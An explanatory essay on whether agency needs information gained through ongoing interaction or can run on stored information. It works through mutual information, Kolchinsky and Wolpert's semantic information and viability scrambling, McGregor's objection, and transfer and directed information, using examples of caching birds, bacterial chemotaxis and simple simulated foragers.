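# Does agency require information gained through interaction, or is stored information enough?

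## The question and the measures behind it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* begins by defining an agent, in a general sense, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. Acting with any success usually requires information. An animal searching for food has to head for the right place more often than it would by chance, so something in the animal has to match something in its surroundings. The match may exist before the animal sets out, or the animal may build it along the way by taking in signals. Philosophers of action, theoretical biologists and information theorists have all had views on whether an agent must keep gaining information through interaction or can rely on having enough stored at the start.

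Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, illustrate the contrast with two organisms. One is a bird that hides food around a forest and eats it later. Its survival depends on a memory formed before food becomes scarce. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* describes an experiment by Sherry and colleagues that isolates this memory. Marsh tits stored sunflower seeds in an indoor arena with an opaque cup over one eye. In these birds, each eye sends its signals to the opposite half of the brain, so only one half received visual information about where the seeds were stored. When the birds searched with the same eye covered, they recovered the seeds with normal success. When the experimenters moved the cup to the other eye, success fell to the level of random search. The birds could still see the arena, but the open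 eye now served the half of the brain that had no record of the caches.

The other organism is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which climbs chemical gradients toward food. It swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and it senses whether the concentration of an attractant is rising or falling. *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli* reports that runs tend to last longer while the concentration rises, which biases the random walk up the gradient. A run typically takes a few seconds, and according to *Theory for the optimal detection of time-varying signals in cellular sensing systems*, the cell averages its measurements over roughly a tenth of a second. The bacterium has no map, so it could not steer if it stopped sampling.

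Both organisms use stored information as well as information gained through interaction. Black-capped chickadees do not go back to caches that they have emptied or found empty, so they must revise what they remember. Scrub jays prefer freshly buried wax worms to peanuts, but they turn to the peanuts once the worms have had time to rot. *Why might animals remember?* reports that they also change their expectations about a food when they find that other items of that kind have decayed at an unexpected rate. The bacterium has a short memory, which it needs to compare present conditions with past ones. *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* (Chatterjee, Azeredo da Silveira and Kafri, 2011) models its switching between runs and tumbles as a response to the concentrations it met in the past.

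Suppose the bird starts the winter with an accurate map of its caches. It uses the map to fly from one cache to the next, and it eats and survives, but it learns nothing more about where food is. Is it still acting, or has it become something like a wound-up clock?

### Entropy and mutual information

Judging whether one kind of information is enough for agency requires a way to measure it. The standard measures come from Claude Shannon's information theory and can be explained with a simple example, a forest with two hiding places.

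Suppose the food lies at location A or location B, with equal probability. Call the location Y. The *entropy* of Y is the average uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For two equally likely places this comes to 1 bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. Now let X be the state of the bird's memory, which also points to A or to B. The *conditional entropy* H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about the food that remains, on average, for someone who has learned what the memory points to. *Mutual information* is the difference:

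I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

If the memory always points to the right place, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the memory is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, the mutual information is 0. The values between these extremes are less obvious. If the memory is right 90% of the time, with errors equally likely in both directions, the joint probabilities are as follows.

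| | Food at A | Food at B |
|---|---|---|
| Memory points to A | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Memory points to B | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Whichever place the memory indicates, the food is there with probability 0.9 and at the other place with probability 0.1. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.469 bits, so the mutual information is about 0.531 bits. An error rate of one in ten removes nearly half the information because nothing shows which memories are wrong.

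An equivalent formula makes it plainer what the quantity compares:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The denominator is the probability that each pair of states would have if memory and food were independent. Mutual information therefore measures only how far the two are from independence. If a bird's memory always pointed to the wrong place, the bird would starve by trusting it, but the memory would still carry 1 bit, because anyone who knew of the fault could work out where the food was.

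The measure is also symmetric, so the location of the food carries exactly as much information about the memory as the memory carries about the location. It doesn't show how the match arose. The bird may have watched the food go in, or somebody may have set up the bird and the forest to agree. Habit can also produce part of the match. *Flexible use of memory by food-caching birds* reports that individual chickadees had stable preferences for different parts of an arena. A bird that both hides and searches in its favourite part will find food there without remembering any particular site. The measure can therefore only be a starting point for asking whether information must be gained in a certain way.

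Mutual information also causes trouble in arguments about agency because it is a property of a probability distribution over cases, not of any single case. Suppose that one afternoon a bird's memory points to A and the food is at A. That description contains no uncertainty for the memory to reduce. To calculate mutual information, one has to specify the alternatives: how often the food would have been at B, and what the memory would have been then. This is why Kolchinsky and Wolpert refer to a distribution over birds in forests rather than a single bird.

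The choice of distribution can greatly change the amount of information measured. If the food is at A in nine cases out of ten, a flawless memory carries only 0.469 bits, because there was less uncertainty to remove. If the food is always at A, a bird that always flies to A always finds it, yet the mutual information between bird and food is zero. The zero means only that the food's location did not vary within the chosen set of cases, not that this bird is worse fitted to its world than the one with a full bit. Anyone who claims that a system succeeds "on stored information" or "without information" should therefore specify which cases the claim covers.

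Pointwise measures score single cases, but each score still depends on the probabilities in the table, and therefore on cases that did not happen. These measures take the logarithm in the last formula for one pair of states, without averaging. With the 90% memory, a case in which memory and food agree scores log₂(0.45/0.25), about 0.85 bits, and a case in which they disagree scores log₂(0.05/0.25), about −2.32 bits. The weighted average of the two is again 0.531 bits.

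The last measure needed here is *conditional mutual information*: how much one variable reduces the uncertainty about another when a third is already known.

I(Y;S|X) = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,S)

Let S be a clear look at both hiding places. The look adds 1 bit for a bird with no memory, 0.469 bits for a bird with the 90% memory, and nothing for a bird with perfect memory. For the second bird, memory already supplies the rest of the full bit. All three birds have equally good eyes and receive the same light, so the amount the look adds differs only because of the information each bird already has.

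Conditioning can also raise the figure. Suppose a separate coin toss decides whether a flag stands at A or B, and the bird remembers only whether the food is beside the flag. This memory alone carries 0 bits about the food's location, but it carries 1 bit once the bird sees the flag. Stored information may therefore be useless until new information arrives, and simply comparing the bits stored with the bits received would miss this.

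These measures allow working definitions of the two kinds of information. *Stored information* is the mutual information between a system and its environment at the start of the period under study. *Acquired information* is information about the environment that enters the system during that period. Transfer entropy, a common measure of acquired information, is a conditional mutual information that excludes what the system's own state already accounted for.

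Both definitions depend on the choice of starting point. The bird's memory of where it hid its food counts as stored information if the period starts in November, after the food was hidden, but as acquired information if it starts in September, because the bird then forms the memory during the period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept this and let the investigator choose a timescale that suits the system. For human beings, they suggest anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction times, to about 100 years. So any claim that stored information is enough means that it is enough from a chosen starting point onward.

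### What counts as an agent

In the broadest sense of "agency", the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, anything that enters into causal relations acts on something, so agents are everywhere. Philosophers usually use the word much more narrowly. On what the encyclopedia calls the standard conception, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, agency is the capacity to act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for reasons. Someone who turns on a light in order to see acts in this sense. If the light also alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is something the person did too, but only because it resulted from something they did intentionally.

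The debate about stored and acquired information mostly treats an agent as a system that acts on its surroundings for ends of its own, a definition that a bacterium could satisfy. Human intentional action is a poor starting point because it brings in beliefs, plans and reasoning before the question of information has been raised. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, makes the related complaint that philosophers who take intentional action as their model find it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

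Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde give two examples in *Defining Agency* that show why both halves of that phrase matter. A kitten warmed by its mother gets something it needs, but it is not the agent because the mother does the warming. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of a tremor, but the tremor is not an action because it serves no end. The bacterium that swims toward food meets both conditions.

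An end is a system's own when it does not depend on someone else assigning it. The minimal candidate is self-maintenance. An organism has to keep doing things to go on existing, and whether it succeeds makes a difference to it regardless of what an observer wants. Kolchinsky and Wolpert contrast this with the usual practice in economics and statistics, where the investigator supplies the goal as a function to be maximised. They argue that information that helps toward such a goal has meaning for the investigator, but not necessarily for the system. Self-maintenance has the advantage of presupposing neither a mind nor a designer, and richer notions of an end can add their own conditions to it, though not everyone will accept that mere persistence counts as an end.

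It also leaves the question open, unlike some definitions. Several of the definitions that Barandiaran and colleagues collect from robotics and artificial intelligence include sensing or continuous interaction in the meaning of "agent". Anyone who starts from one of these has answered the question by stipulation, and needs a further reason to convince someone who uses the word differently.

### Three readings of "requires"

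"Requires" is nearly as ambiguous as "agency". The claim that agency requires information gained through interaction can mean any of three things, and disputes about it often depend on which meaning people have in mind.

The strictest reading, *current exchange*, is that a system acts only while it is taking in information. On this reading, if a bird flew the last metre to a remembered cache with its eyes shut and no other sense at work, it would not be acting over that metre. Most people would find that strange, given that the bird could open its eyes at any moment.

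That reply appeals to *capacity for exchange*, the reading on which an agent must be able to take in information but need not be doing so now. The bird with its eyes shut is then still an agent. But if an injury permanently destroyed all its senses in mid-flight while its wings kept it on course to the cache, the bird would lose that capacity and so, on this reading, would no longer be an agent. This is so even though the flight might look just as it would have without the injury.

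*Past exchange* requires that information taken in earlier has shaped the system. The injured bird still meets this condition, because it got its map by hiding the food and looking at the place. A cell that chemists have just assembled fails it at the instant its receptors encounter their first molecules of attractant. The cell is taking in information, so it has the capacity to do so, but no earlier exchange has shaped it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would not count this against the cell, because they set out to define meaningful information without regard to a system's origin or history.

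Anything currently exchanging information has the capacity to do so, but past exchange implies neither current exchange nor the capacity for it. Whether an organism meets the strictest reading, current exchange, also depends on the period considered. No organism takes in information at a single instant, and a bacterium needs a tenth of a second to get a usable measurement. Over a whole winter, the bird's blind metre is a negligible part of months of looking and listening. A defender of current exchange must therefore say how long a gap may last before agency lapses, and it is hard to see what would determine that length.

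Barandiaran and colleagues make a comparable allowance for an agent's output. They hold that an agent must be able to alter the terms of its interaction with the environment, and must do so at certain times, but not necessarily always. If that is right for output, a similar allowance for input has some appeal. It would also limit what a successful flight on stored information could prove. If the bird with its eyes shut is acting, agency does not require current exchange with the environment. But the bird can still open its eyes, and it learned its map by looking, so its flight would not show that agency is possible without the capacity for such exchange or a history of it.

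## Information a system already holds

The tissues of an animal that lives on maize contain more of the isotope carbon-13 than those of an animal that lives on wheat, so an animal's body carries information about the plants around it. But as McGregor notes in *Embodied Sensorimotor (Hyper)intensionality* (2025), this information has no known effect on anything the animal does. A bird's memory of where it stored food keeps the bird alive, though the mutual information between animal and environment could be equally high in both cases.

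Kolchinsky and Wolpert separate the two cases by working out what would happen if someone broke the match. They use the term *syntactic information* for any correlation between a system and its environment, and *semantic information* for the part that affects whether the system goes on existing. When the correlation is there from the start, they call this part *stored semantic information*. (A parallel measure, observed semantic information, covers what the system takes in afterwards.)

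### Breaking the match

The calculation begins with a joint probability distribution p(x₀, y₀) over the states of the system and the environment at time 0. The two then interact until a later time τ, which the investigator picks. For the bird whose memory is right 90% of the time, the starting distribution is the table of four probabilities given earlier.

The investigator now replaces the joint distribution with the product of its marginals, p(x₀)p(y₀). This makes system and environment independent, so all four entries in the table become 0.25. It is like taking many birds, each from its own forest, and reassigning them to the forests at random. The number of birds that remember A stays the same, as does the number of forests with food at A. The birds still fly to the location they remember, but their memories are no longer correlated with where the food is, so the share that find food at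 the first attempt falls from 90% to 50%.

The last step is to run the same dynamics from both starting points and compare the system's condition at time τ. This requires a *viability function*, a number for how far the system still exists. Kolchinsky and Wolpert use the negative entropy of the system's state:

V = −H(X_τ) = Σ p(x_τ) log₂ p(x_τ)

The viability value of the stored information is the amount of viability that scrambling destroys:

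ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled)

The entropy here is uncertainty about the system's own condition at the end, not about where the food is. It has a connection with survival because living things occupy a tiny corner of the possible arrangements of their matter. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that the atoms of an *E. coli* cell have about 2 to the power 46 million times as many possible arrangements as there are arrangements that make a living cell. If the probability spreads over a large share of the possible states, little of it can fall in that corner. They derive an approximate bound for a system with N possible states, of which n are viable:

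P(viable) ≲ (log₂ N − H) / (log₂ N − log₂ n)

For instance, if a system has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and 2¹⁰ of them are viable, an entropy of 55 bits limits its chance of being viable to about (100 − 55)/(100 − 10), or one half.

Three thought experiments illustrate the test. Rocks change so slowly that swapping them between fields would hardly affect how many crumble to dust within a year, so a rock's correlations with its field do nothing to preserve it. A hurricane is a harder case, because it lasts only while energy flows through it from warm ocean to cold atmosphere. Even so, hurricanes swapped between different parts of the summertime Caribbean would be in much the same condition an hour later. If food-caching birds were swapped between forests, they couldn't find their food, and more of them would die within the year. The viability value of information is therefore low for the rock and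 the hurricane and high for the bird. *The Physics of Life* (Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues, 2025), which Kolchinsky co-authored, also suggests that hurricanes may sustain themselves without semantic information.

A hurricane depends heavily on warm water, but scrambling doesn't reveal this because every environment in the chosen distribution has warm water. The test detects a need only if some surroundings in the distribution meet it and others don't. A wider distribution, with strong storms over warm water and weak ones over cold, might well give hurricanes a higher score. Likewise, shuffling changes nothing for birds that always fly to A in forests where the food is always at A.

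### Finding the bits that matter

Scrambling all of a system's information about its environment shows whether that information affects its survival, but not which part does. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system with 1,001 bits of such information. One bit indicates which of two places has food, and the other 1,000 have no effect on survival. Scrambling all 1,001 bits harms the system, but only because it loses the bit about food.

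To isolate that bit, the investigator scrambles selectively, by *coarse-graining*. A function φ gives every state of the environment a label, and some states may share one. The investigator then shuffles systems only among environments with the same label. In symbols, the probability of a system state given an environment becomes its probability given the label:

p̂(x₀ | y₀) = p(x₀ | φ(y₀))

After the scrambling, the system's state carries information only about the environment's label. If every environment has its own label, nothing changes, and if they all share one label, the result is full scrambling. Some labellings between these extremes leave viability at time τ unchanged, and the *optimal intervention* uses the one that preserves the fewest bits. Any further scrambling would change the system's viability, so all the remaining information counts as semantic. The *semantic efficiency*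 is the fraction of the original mutual information that is semantic.

In a small simulated example, an agent lives in a row of five locations, and a single unit of food is equally likely to be at any of them. The agent starts at location 3, the middle, with a target that always matches the food's location. At each step it moves toward the target, and it eats if it comes within one location of the food. Its satiation level starts at 5 and drops by one at every step without a meal. The agent is dead when the level reaches zero. Kolchinsky and Wolpert assign death an internal entropy of 100 bits because there are many more ways of being dead than alive.

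The agent knows which of five equally likely locations has the food, so the initial mutual information is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But if the food is at location 2, 3 or 4, the agent is already close enough to eat it. It can confuse these three locations and still eat, so one label is enough for all of them. Locations 1 and 5 each need their own label. If they shared one, an agent with food at the left end would move the wrong way half the time.

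The optimal intervention therefore leaves three labels, with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. Their entropy is −2(0.2 log₂ 0.2) − 0.6 log₂ 0.6, or about 1.37 bits, which is the stored semantic information. Dividing by 2.32 gives a semantic efficiency of about 0.6.

| Starting distribution | Mutual information (bits) | Viability lost by step 5 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2.32 | 0 |
| Locations 2, 3 and 4 merged | 1.37 | 0 |
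| Fully scrambled | 0 | 22.1 |

The loss of 22.1 bits comes mainly from deaths. With death set at 100 bits, each extra percentage point of mortality lowers viability by about one bit. An agent with a random target still eats whenever the food is in one of the middle three places, and sometimes goes the right way by luck when the food is elsewhere, which limits the loss.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent that moves away from its target. It has the same 2.32 bits of mutual information and the same 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the viability value of its information is about −13.7 bits, so it would do better with a random target. The bird whose memory always points to the wrong hiding place would likewise do better searching at random. The *amount* of semantic information is never negative, because it counts the bits that affect survival, whether they help or harm. A claim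 that a system has enough stored information therefore has to specify the value of that information as well as the amount.

### What a bit costs and what it is worth

Creating a correlation between two independent systems takes work. At temperature T the minimum is k_B T ln 2 per bit, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The possible benefit is far larger than the work a bit requires. Suppose a hamburger containing a million joules of usable energy is equally likely to be at A or B, and a system has time to visit only one of them. A system with one bit of information about the location always gets the hamburger. A system without the bit saves the work it requires but misses the hamburger half the time, and so loses 500,000 joules on average. At room temperature, that energy could have lowered the system's entropy by more than 10²⁶ bits, while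 the saved work could have lowered it by one. *When is a bit worth much more than kT ln2?* (2017) makes the same comparison with an apple in one of two boxes, and argues that a bit about a macroscopic system can generally bring large gains of this kind.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert express the comparison as a *thermodynamic multiplier*, the viability value divided by the initial mutual information:

κ = ΔV / I(X₀;Y₀)

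For the five-location agent, the multiplier is 22.1/2.32, or about 9.5. Each bit of work saved could have added one bit of viability, so the information adds about 9.5 times as much viability as the minimum work it required could have added. Bits that don't help the agent survive lower the multiplier. If the agent had never distinguished between the middle three locations, it would have survived just as often with 1.37 bits, and its multiplier would have been about 16.

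The figure of 9.5 depends on the 100 bits assigned to death, so it is not an estimate for any real organism. Assigning 1,000 bits would make the multiplier roughly ten times as large. The calculation also ignores any interaction energy between the system and its environment, which could change how much energy it takes to create or scramble the match.

The multiplier also does not show what did the work of acquiring the information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the actual work may exceed the minimum, and that the environment or an outside agent who prepares the starting state may do it. A system can therefore begin with highly valuable information that it did no work to get.

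### Choices left to the investigator

The viability function looks like the externally supplied goals that Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise in economics and statistics. They acknowledge that the scientist chooses it, but defend the choice in three ways. A viability function must apply to any physical system, from a rock to a galaxy, whereas utility functions are made for particular situations. An agent must also continue to exist to achieve almost any goal. And it may be possible in principle to derive the function from the dynamics, for example from the states toward which the system and its environment tend to settle.

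Later papers with Kolchinsky as a co-author make a stronger claim. In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) call viability "endogenously defined", and Bartlett and colleagues call it an emergent property of the dynamics. But Sowinski and colleagues measure viability by a simulated forager's expected lifetime, while Bartlett and colleagues allow either low entropy or avoidance of a death-like state as the measure. The dynamics determine how long a forager lives, but they don't determine that viability should be measured by lifetime.

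The choice of measure sometimes makes little difference. Sowinski and colleagues found that any percentile of the lifetime distribution gave a curve of the same general shape as the average. These are all measures of lifetime, though, so their agreement doesn't show that entropy would give the same result. The method also works with goals unrelated to survival. *A Role for Bottom-Up Synthetic Cells in the Internet of Bio-Nano Things?* adapts it to nonliving artificial cells by measuring how well they complete predefined tasks, such as responding to a chemical signal by making a toxin that kills cancer cells. The information then has meaning relative to the designer's purpose.

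Negative entropy has a further weakness as a measure of survival. Under the bound given above, high entropy makes viability unlikely, but low entropy doesn't guarantee it. If death carried no internal entropy in the five-location model, a population of agents that had all died in the same state would have an entropy of zero, the best possible score. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee that a system keeps its identity, since a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy.

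Kolchinsky and Wolpert consider replacing their measure of viability with the probability that the system is in a viable state. That would measure survival directly, but it requires a list of the viable states, which is extremely hard to draw up even for *E. coli*. Distance from thermodynamic equilibrium is another candidate, but a system connected to both a hot and a cold reservoir may have no equilibrium state from which to measure it.

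The boundary of the system matters as much as the viability function. If the investigator counts the caches as part of the bird, like its body fat, the match between memory and food lies inside the system and is no longer information about the environment, even though neither the bird nor the forest has changed. LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, treat the boundary between agent and environment as part of the observer's description. They propose checking whether results hold across several plausible boundaries, but leave this for future work.

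How much stored information matters depends on the timescale. In the five-location world, an agent that never eats starves at the fifth step. Scrambling the stored information has therefore reduced viability very little at step 3, but by 22.1 bits at step 5. Because there is only one unit of food, the agents that eat it starve some steps later, and from then on it hardly matters which agents started with an accurate target. For this agent, stored information can be enough only for a certain number of steps.

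Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that investigators could choose the boundary, timescale and starting distribution more objectively by finding those that maximise semantic information. They also propose this as a way to identify agents. Investigators would then have less choice, but still some, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave open whether to maximise the amount of semantic information, its viability value or the multiplier.

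### Having information and being ready to use it

McGregor raises a different objection, which would remain even if everyone agreed on the boundary, timescale and viability function. Someone tells Alice a number N, say 245, and asks her to work out 317 × N in her head. At one moment she has understood the number but not begun the calculation. A little later she has the answer, 77,665, ready to say.

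Each value of N gives a different product, so information about one is equally information about the other. If Alice forgets nothing, her internal state has the same mutual information with N at both moments. The semantic information is also the same if success is measured by correct answers instead of survival, because scrambling the information at either moment would make her answer for the wrong number. But she can reply immediately only at the later moment. McGregor concludes that the measure of semantic information captures the content of useful information but not its form.

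He draws a comparison with belief. "There are seven biscuits in the jar" and "the number of biscuits squared, plus five, is fifty-four" are true in the same circumstances, but a person can believe the first without believing the second. He argues that this difference in form does not depend on language. A bacterium that detects a burst of chemicals must also process the signal before its flagella turn the right way, and the form of its internal state changes as it does so.

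The objection does not undermine the scrambling test. McGregor shows that the test gives the right result in a variation where Alice has swallowed a capsule containing a slip of paper with N written on it. Her body then carries full information about N before anyone speaks to her. Scrambling the match between the slip and the number would not affect her answer, so the information is meaningless to her under the test. McGregor does not offer a formal measure of form to add to the account.

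Kolchinsky and Wolpert could draw two replies from their 2018 paper. They say there that their framework sidesteps the question of what internal models or representations a system uses, so they could accept the example as a limit on its scope. They could also appeal to the timescale. Suppose Alice must answer within one second. Before the calculation, she will fail whether or not her information is accurate, so scrambling it makes no difference and her semantic information is zero. After the calculation, scrambling would make her answer wrong, so the same information is fully semantic. The measure then distinguishes the two moments, but only when the deadline is tight. If Alice has a minute, it again gives the same result for both.

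McGregor also notes that the optimal intervention may not be unique, so a state may not have a single semantic content. Kolchinsky and Wolpert interpret such cases as redundancy. A bird that remembers two equally good caches but has time to reach only one can lose either memory without harm, but not both. The minimum number of bits is the same whichever memory the investigator keeps, so the amount of semantic information is well defined even though its content is not. The count leaves out the spare memory, which would matter if the first cache were empty.

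Alice's calculation shows that the number of useful bits a system has does not determine whether it can act on them yet. She learns nothing new about N between the two moments, but she becomes able to answer through internal work alone.

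## Information a system takes in over time

Alice hears her number once and does the rest by arithmetic, but a bacterium climbing a gradient has to keep checking whether conditions are improving. To measure the information it gains at each moment, we have to exclude what its state already carried about its surroundings. Transfer entropy is designed to do this.

### Transfer entropy

Schreiber, in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000), started from a weakness of mutual information. Two systems may match because one is influencing the other now, or because they share a history or respond to the same input. Comparing one system's present with the other's past is an improvement, but it still doesn't tell these cases apart. Schreiber proposed comparing two predictions of a system's next state, one that uses only the system's own past and one that also uses the environment's past. With a single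 past state on each side, the transfer entropy from environment Y to system X is

T(Y→X) = I(Yₜ; Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) = H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ) − H(Xₜ₊₁ | Xₜ, Yₜ)

If the environment makes no difference to what the system does next, the two entropies are equal and the transfer is zero. Unlike mutual information, the measure depends on direction, so the transfer from system to environment may be quite different from the transfer from environment to system.

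Schreiber tested transfer entropy on a simulated row of 100 numbers. Each number was updated from its own last value and that of its neighbour on one side, so influence could travel only one way along the row. Time-delayed mutual information was often above zero in both directions, but transfer entropy against the direction of influence was consistent with zero at every coupling strength. At one strength, the row settled into a regular alternation in which neighbours shared 1 bit of mutual information but transfer entropy was zero in both directions.

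The result depends on what the investigator counts as the system's state. Suppose a bird flies with its eyes shut toward a cache, guided by a memory that is right 90% of the time. If the investigator records only the bird's position, its direction at take-off gives 0.531 bits about the food that its earlier position did not, and the formula counts them as transfer even though no information has entered the bird. If Xₜ includes the memory, the transfer is correctly zero. Schreiber's general formula allows several past states on each side, which helps when a system's history contains information missing from its present visible state. It would not help here, because the bird's earlier positions contained no information about the memory.

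### Gains and losses

For an environment that stays fixed, transfer entropy fits into a simple balance. Let Y be the location of the food. One can count the information that the bird's old and new states jointly carry about Y by starting with either state:

I(Y;Xₜ) + I(Y;Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) = I(Y;Xₜ₊₁) + I(Y;Xₜ|Xₜ₊₁)

Rearranging gives

I(Y;Xₜ₊₁) = I(Y;Xₜ) + I(Y;Xₜ₊₁|Xₜ) − I(Y;Xₜ|Xₜ₊₁)

The information a system holds after a transfer equals the information it held before, plus the information transferred, minus what it forgets. The forgotten information is whatever the old state could still add for someone who knows the new one. *Thermodynamic aspects of information transfer in complex dynamical systems* (2016) describes a limit on a system's entropy production that involves both the change in mutual information and the transfer entropy.

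Suppose a bird starts with no idea which of two places has the food and then gets two glimpses. Each glimpse is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first glimpse gives the bird 0.531 bits of information about where the food is, the same amount as the memory that was right 90% of the time.

The second glimpse agrees with the first in 82% of cases (0.9² + 0.1²). When they agree, they are right with probability 0.81/0.82, or about 98.8%, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. In the other 18% of cases they disagree, and the bird is back to one full bit of uncertainty. The average uncertainty is 0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1, or about 0.258 bits. The bird therefore has 0.742 bits of information. The second glimpse contributed 0.211 of those bits, less than the 0.531 it would have provided on its own.

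This assumes that the bird remembers both glimpses. If its memory has room for only one and the second overwrites the first, the transfer is still 0.211 bits, but the bird also forgets 0.211 bits. It ends with 0.531 bits, the amount it had before the second glimpse. A system can therefore take in information indefinitely without increasing the amount it has.

A gain in bits also doesn't always improve the next choice. A bird with one glimpse goes to the right place 90% of the time. With two glimpses, it goes to the right place in the 81% of cases where both are right and in half of the 18% where they disagree, which again totals 90%. The extra 0.211 bits from the second glimpse could still help the bird decide whether to look a third time.

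### Moving the starting time

The two glimpses show how much the choice of starting time matters.

| Period begins | Stored (bits) | Acquired (bits) | Held at the end (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first glimpse | 0 | 0.742 | 0.742 |
| Between the glimpses | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0.742 |
| After the second glimpse | 0.742 | 0 | 0.742 |

The bird, the forest and the glimpses are the same in every row. Someone who wants to show that stored information is enough can always choose a later start for the period, and an opponent can choose an earlier one, but neither choice settles anything about agency. The claim under dispute has to determine the period. If the claim is that the bird acts while it flies to the cache, the period should start at take-off.

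Starting earlier doesn't mean that the bird learned every stored bit by looking. Part of the match between what it has stored and where the food is may come from its habit of hiding food where it likes to search. The balance above leaves this out because it holds the environment fixed. Once the food can move, the match may also grow because the bird moves the food, or shrink because something else moves it and the bird's memory becomes outdated.

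### Directed information

An account of influence in both directions needs whole histories. Write Xᵗ for everything that has happened to the system from moment 1 to moment t, and Yᵗ for the same stretch of the environment's history. The *directed information* from environment to system over n moments is

I(Yⁿ→Xⁿ) = Σ I(Yᵗ; Xₜ | Xᵗ⁻¹), summed from t = 1 to n

Directed information sums, over time, how much the environment's history up to each moment improves a prediction of the system's state from the system's own past. *Directed Information* (Tsur, Sabag and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to Hans Marko's work in the 1960s on two-way communication, and its present form to James Massey in 1990. Marko applied his version to sequences of actions exchanged by two monkeys. In a pattern he called "dictator", one monkey's behaviour was harder to predict from their joint past, and that monkey also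 influenced the other more than it was influenced.

*Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) explains how the two measures differ. Directed information is a sum over time, so it keeps growing as long as new influence arrives, while transfer entropy is the amount for one step. Directed information also uses the full history and the environment's present state, whereas transfer entropy uses only a fixed number of past steps and leaves out the present state.

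Massey's conservation law connects directed information with the mutual information of the two histories:

I(Xⁿ;Yⁿ) = I(Yⁿ→Xⁿ) + Σ I(Xᵗ⁻¹; Yₜ | Yᵗ⁻¹)

The last sum is the directed information from system to environment, with a delay of one moment. We can see why the law holds by imagining that the two take turns. At each moment the environment changes first, in a way that may depend on both pasts. The system then changes in a way that may also depend on what the environment has just done. Any dependence between the histories has to enter at one of these turns, and the delay prevents anything from being counted twice. The delayed sum is never negative, so the mutual information is never smaller than the directed information (*Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes*, 2009). The two are equal only when there is no feedback from system to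 environment, according to *On directed information theory and Granger causality graphs* (2010).

Food that stays put doesn't respond to the bird, so all 0.742 bits from the two glimpses flow from environment to system. In the opposite case, an animal faces a screen that repeats the animal's previous move. If the animal turns left or right at random ten times, the animal's history and the screen's share 9 bits, because the screen copies nine of the ten moves. All 9 bits flow from the animal to the screen, but someone who looked only at the mutual information might conclude that the animal was following the screen closely.

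The law needs an adjustment before it can separate stored from acquired information. At t = 1 there is no past, so the first term of the directed information is I(Y₁;X₁), the match that exists at the start. If the bird with the 90% memory flies blind, the directed information from food to bird comes out as 0.531 bits, although nothing enters the bird during the flight. Taking out the first term, and separating influence from the past from dependence within a single moment, gives four parts:

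shared by the histories = shared at the start + taken in later + sent out later + simultaneous

The simultaneous part is the dependence between the two present states that neither past explains. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) calls this "instantaneous coupling" to stress that it is a statistical dependence and not necessarily a causal link.

### Where transfer entropy misleads

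Even the part "taken in later" measures prediction, and one thing can predict another without influencing it. Suppose a hidden coin toss sets a lamp on or off every minute, and a wire carries the same result to a toy, which turns left or right one minute later. The toy's last turn doesn't help predict its next one, but the lamp predicts it perfectly, so the transfer entropy from lamp to toy is 1 bit per minute. The lamp still doesn't influence the toy, which would turn the same way if the lamp were smashed.

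Schreiber saw the difficulty in his own data. In a sleeping patient with apnea, he found more transfer from heart rate to breathing than in the other direction, but he added that both might be responding to a common external trigger. When the common cause is known, he recommends conditioning on it as well. In the example of the lamp, this brings the transfer down to zero:

I(lamp; next turn | last turn, coin) = 0

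That doesn't help with unmeasured causes, and adding more variables isn't always safe. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* gives the example of two independent numbers, which become dependent once you know their sum.

If the environment includes everything that interacts with the toy, the coin is part of it, and the transfer from the whole environment reflects a real influence. The mistake comes from measuring only the lamp and treating it as the whole environment.

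A different problem remains even when the investigator measures everything. James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, present it with an *exclusive-or* rule, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A lamp with a push-button follows this rule. Each second, someone tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button. A press turns the lamp on if it was off and off if it was on, and without a press the lamp stays as it was. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off.

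Knowing whether the person pressed the button says nothing about whether the lamp is now on, and knowing its previous state says nothing either. Someone who knows both can be certain:

I(press; new state) = 0, but I(press; new state | old state) = 1 bit

The transfer entropy from person to lamp is therefore 1 bit per second, although knowing only the presses doesn't help predict the lamp's state. James and colleagues point out that for someone who already knows about the press, the lamp's old state provides the whole bit instead. They conclude that the bit comes from both sources jointly, and that transfer entropy wrongly attributes it to one of them.

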